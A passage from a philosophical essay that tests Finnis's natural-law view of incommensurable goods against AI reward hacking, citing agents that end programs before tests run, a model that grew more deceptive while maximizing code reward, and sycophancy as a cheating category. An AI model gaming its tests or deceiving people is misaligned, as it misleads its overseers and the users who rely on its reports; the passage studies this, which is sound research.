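This fits Finnis's distinction between technical tasks with a definite goal and other choices, but it does not show that goods are incommensurable. A test design may simply be useless, even if an expert needs a week to find that out. Reinforcement learning would then work badly because the reward arrives slowly, not because there is nothing to measure.

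### Bad proxies and plural goods

Nearly all of these failures involve a single, definite goal, such as a working program or a flag hidden in a computer system. Finnis has no objection to optimizing for goals like these. He could say, without comparing any goods, that an agent that ends the program before the tests run has not done the job. The failures show that a test can be a bad substitute for what its designers want.

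The experiments with gold models could not show more than this even in principle, because the gold model gives every answer one number and so a true value exists by design. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If the plurality of goods causes a separate problem, it would appear in that mismatch.

The spread of misbehaviour from coding to other tasks matters more for the natural law objection. Finnis's exemption for technical tasks seemed to cover a language model while it repairs code, but the same model may also have to choose between a clinic and a library. If badly designed coding tests teach it to deceive the people it works for, it may be more likely to lie to the old man about his land. The exemption is therefore safer to apply to a chess program, which only plays chess, than to a general assistant.

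In these studies, honesty is the closest example of a human good lost while developers optimized something else. Deceiving people damages their knowledge, which is one of Finnis's basic goods, and in Anthropic's experiment the model became more deceptive as it learned to get more reward for code. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is one of the ten categories in *CheatBench*, and it may make a conversation friendlier but less truthful. Still, nobody had to give up honesty to get working code, because better tests would have served both.

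A more direct experiment would train the town's agent on health alone and ask residents to rate its plans separately on health, knowledge and beauty at each stage of training. If beauty collapsed, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts for attributes that compete for resources, the town would have lost beauty while its agent pursued health. A consequentialist could reply that the reward gave the goods the wrong weights.

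To test that reply, the researchers could take plans from different stages, correct any errors about what each would deliver, and ask the residents to compare them, allowing "cannot rank" as an answer. If the residents came to agree as their information improved, better data could repair the proxy. If well-informed residents still could not rank two plans, even after one was slightly improved, more comparisons would not give the developers a number to maximize.
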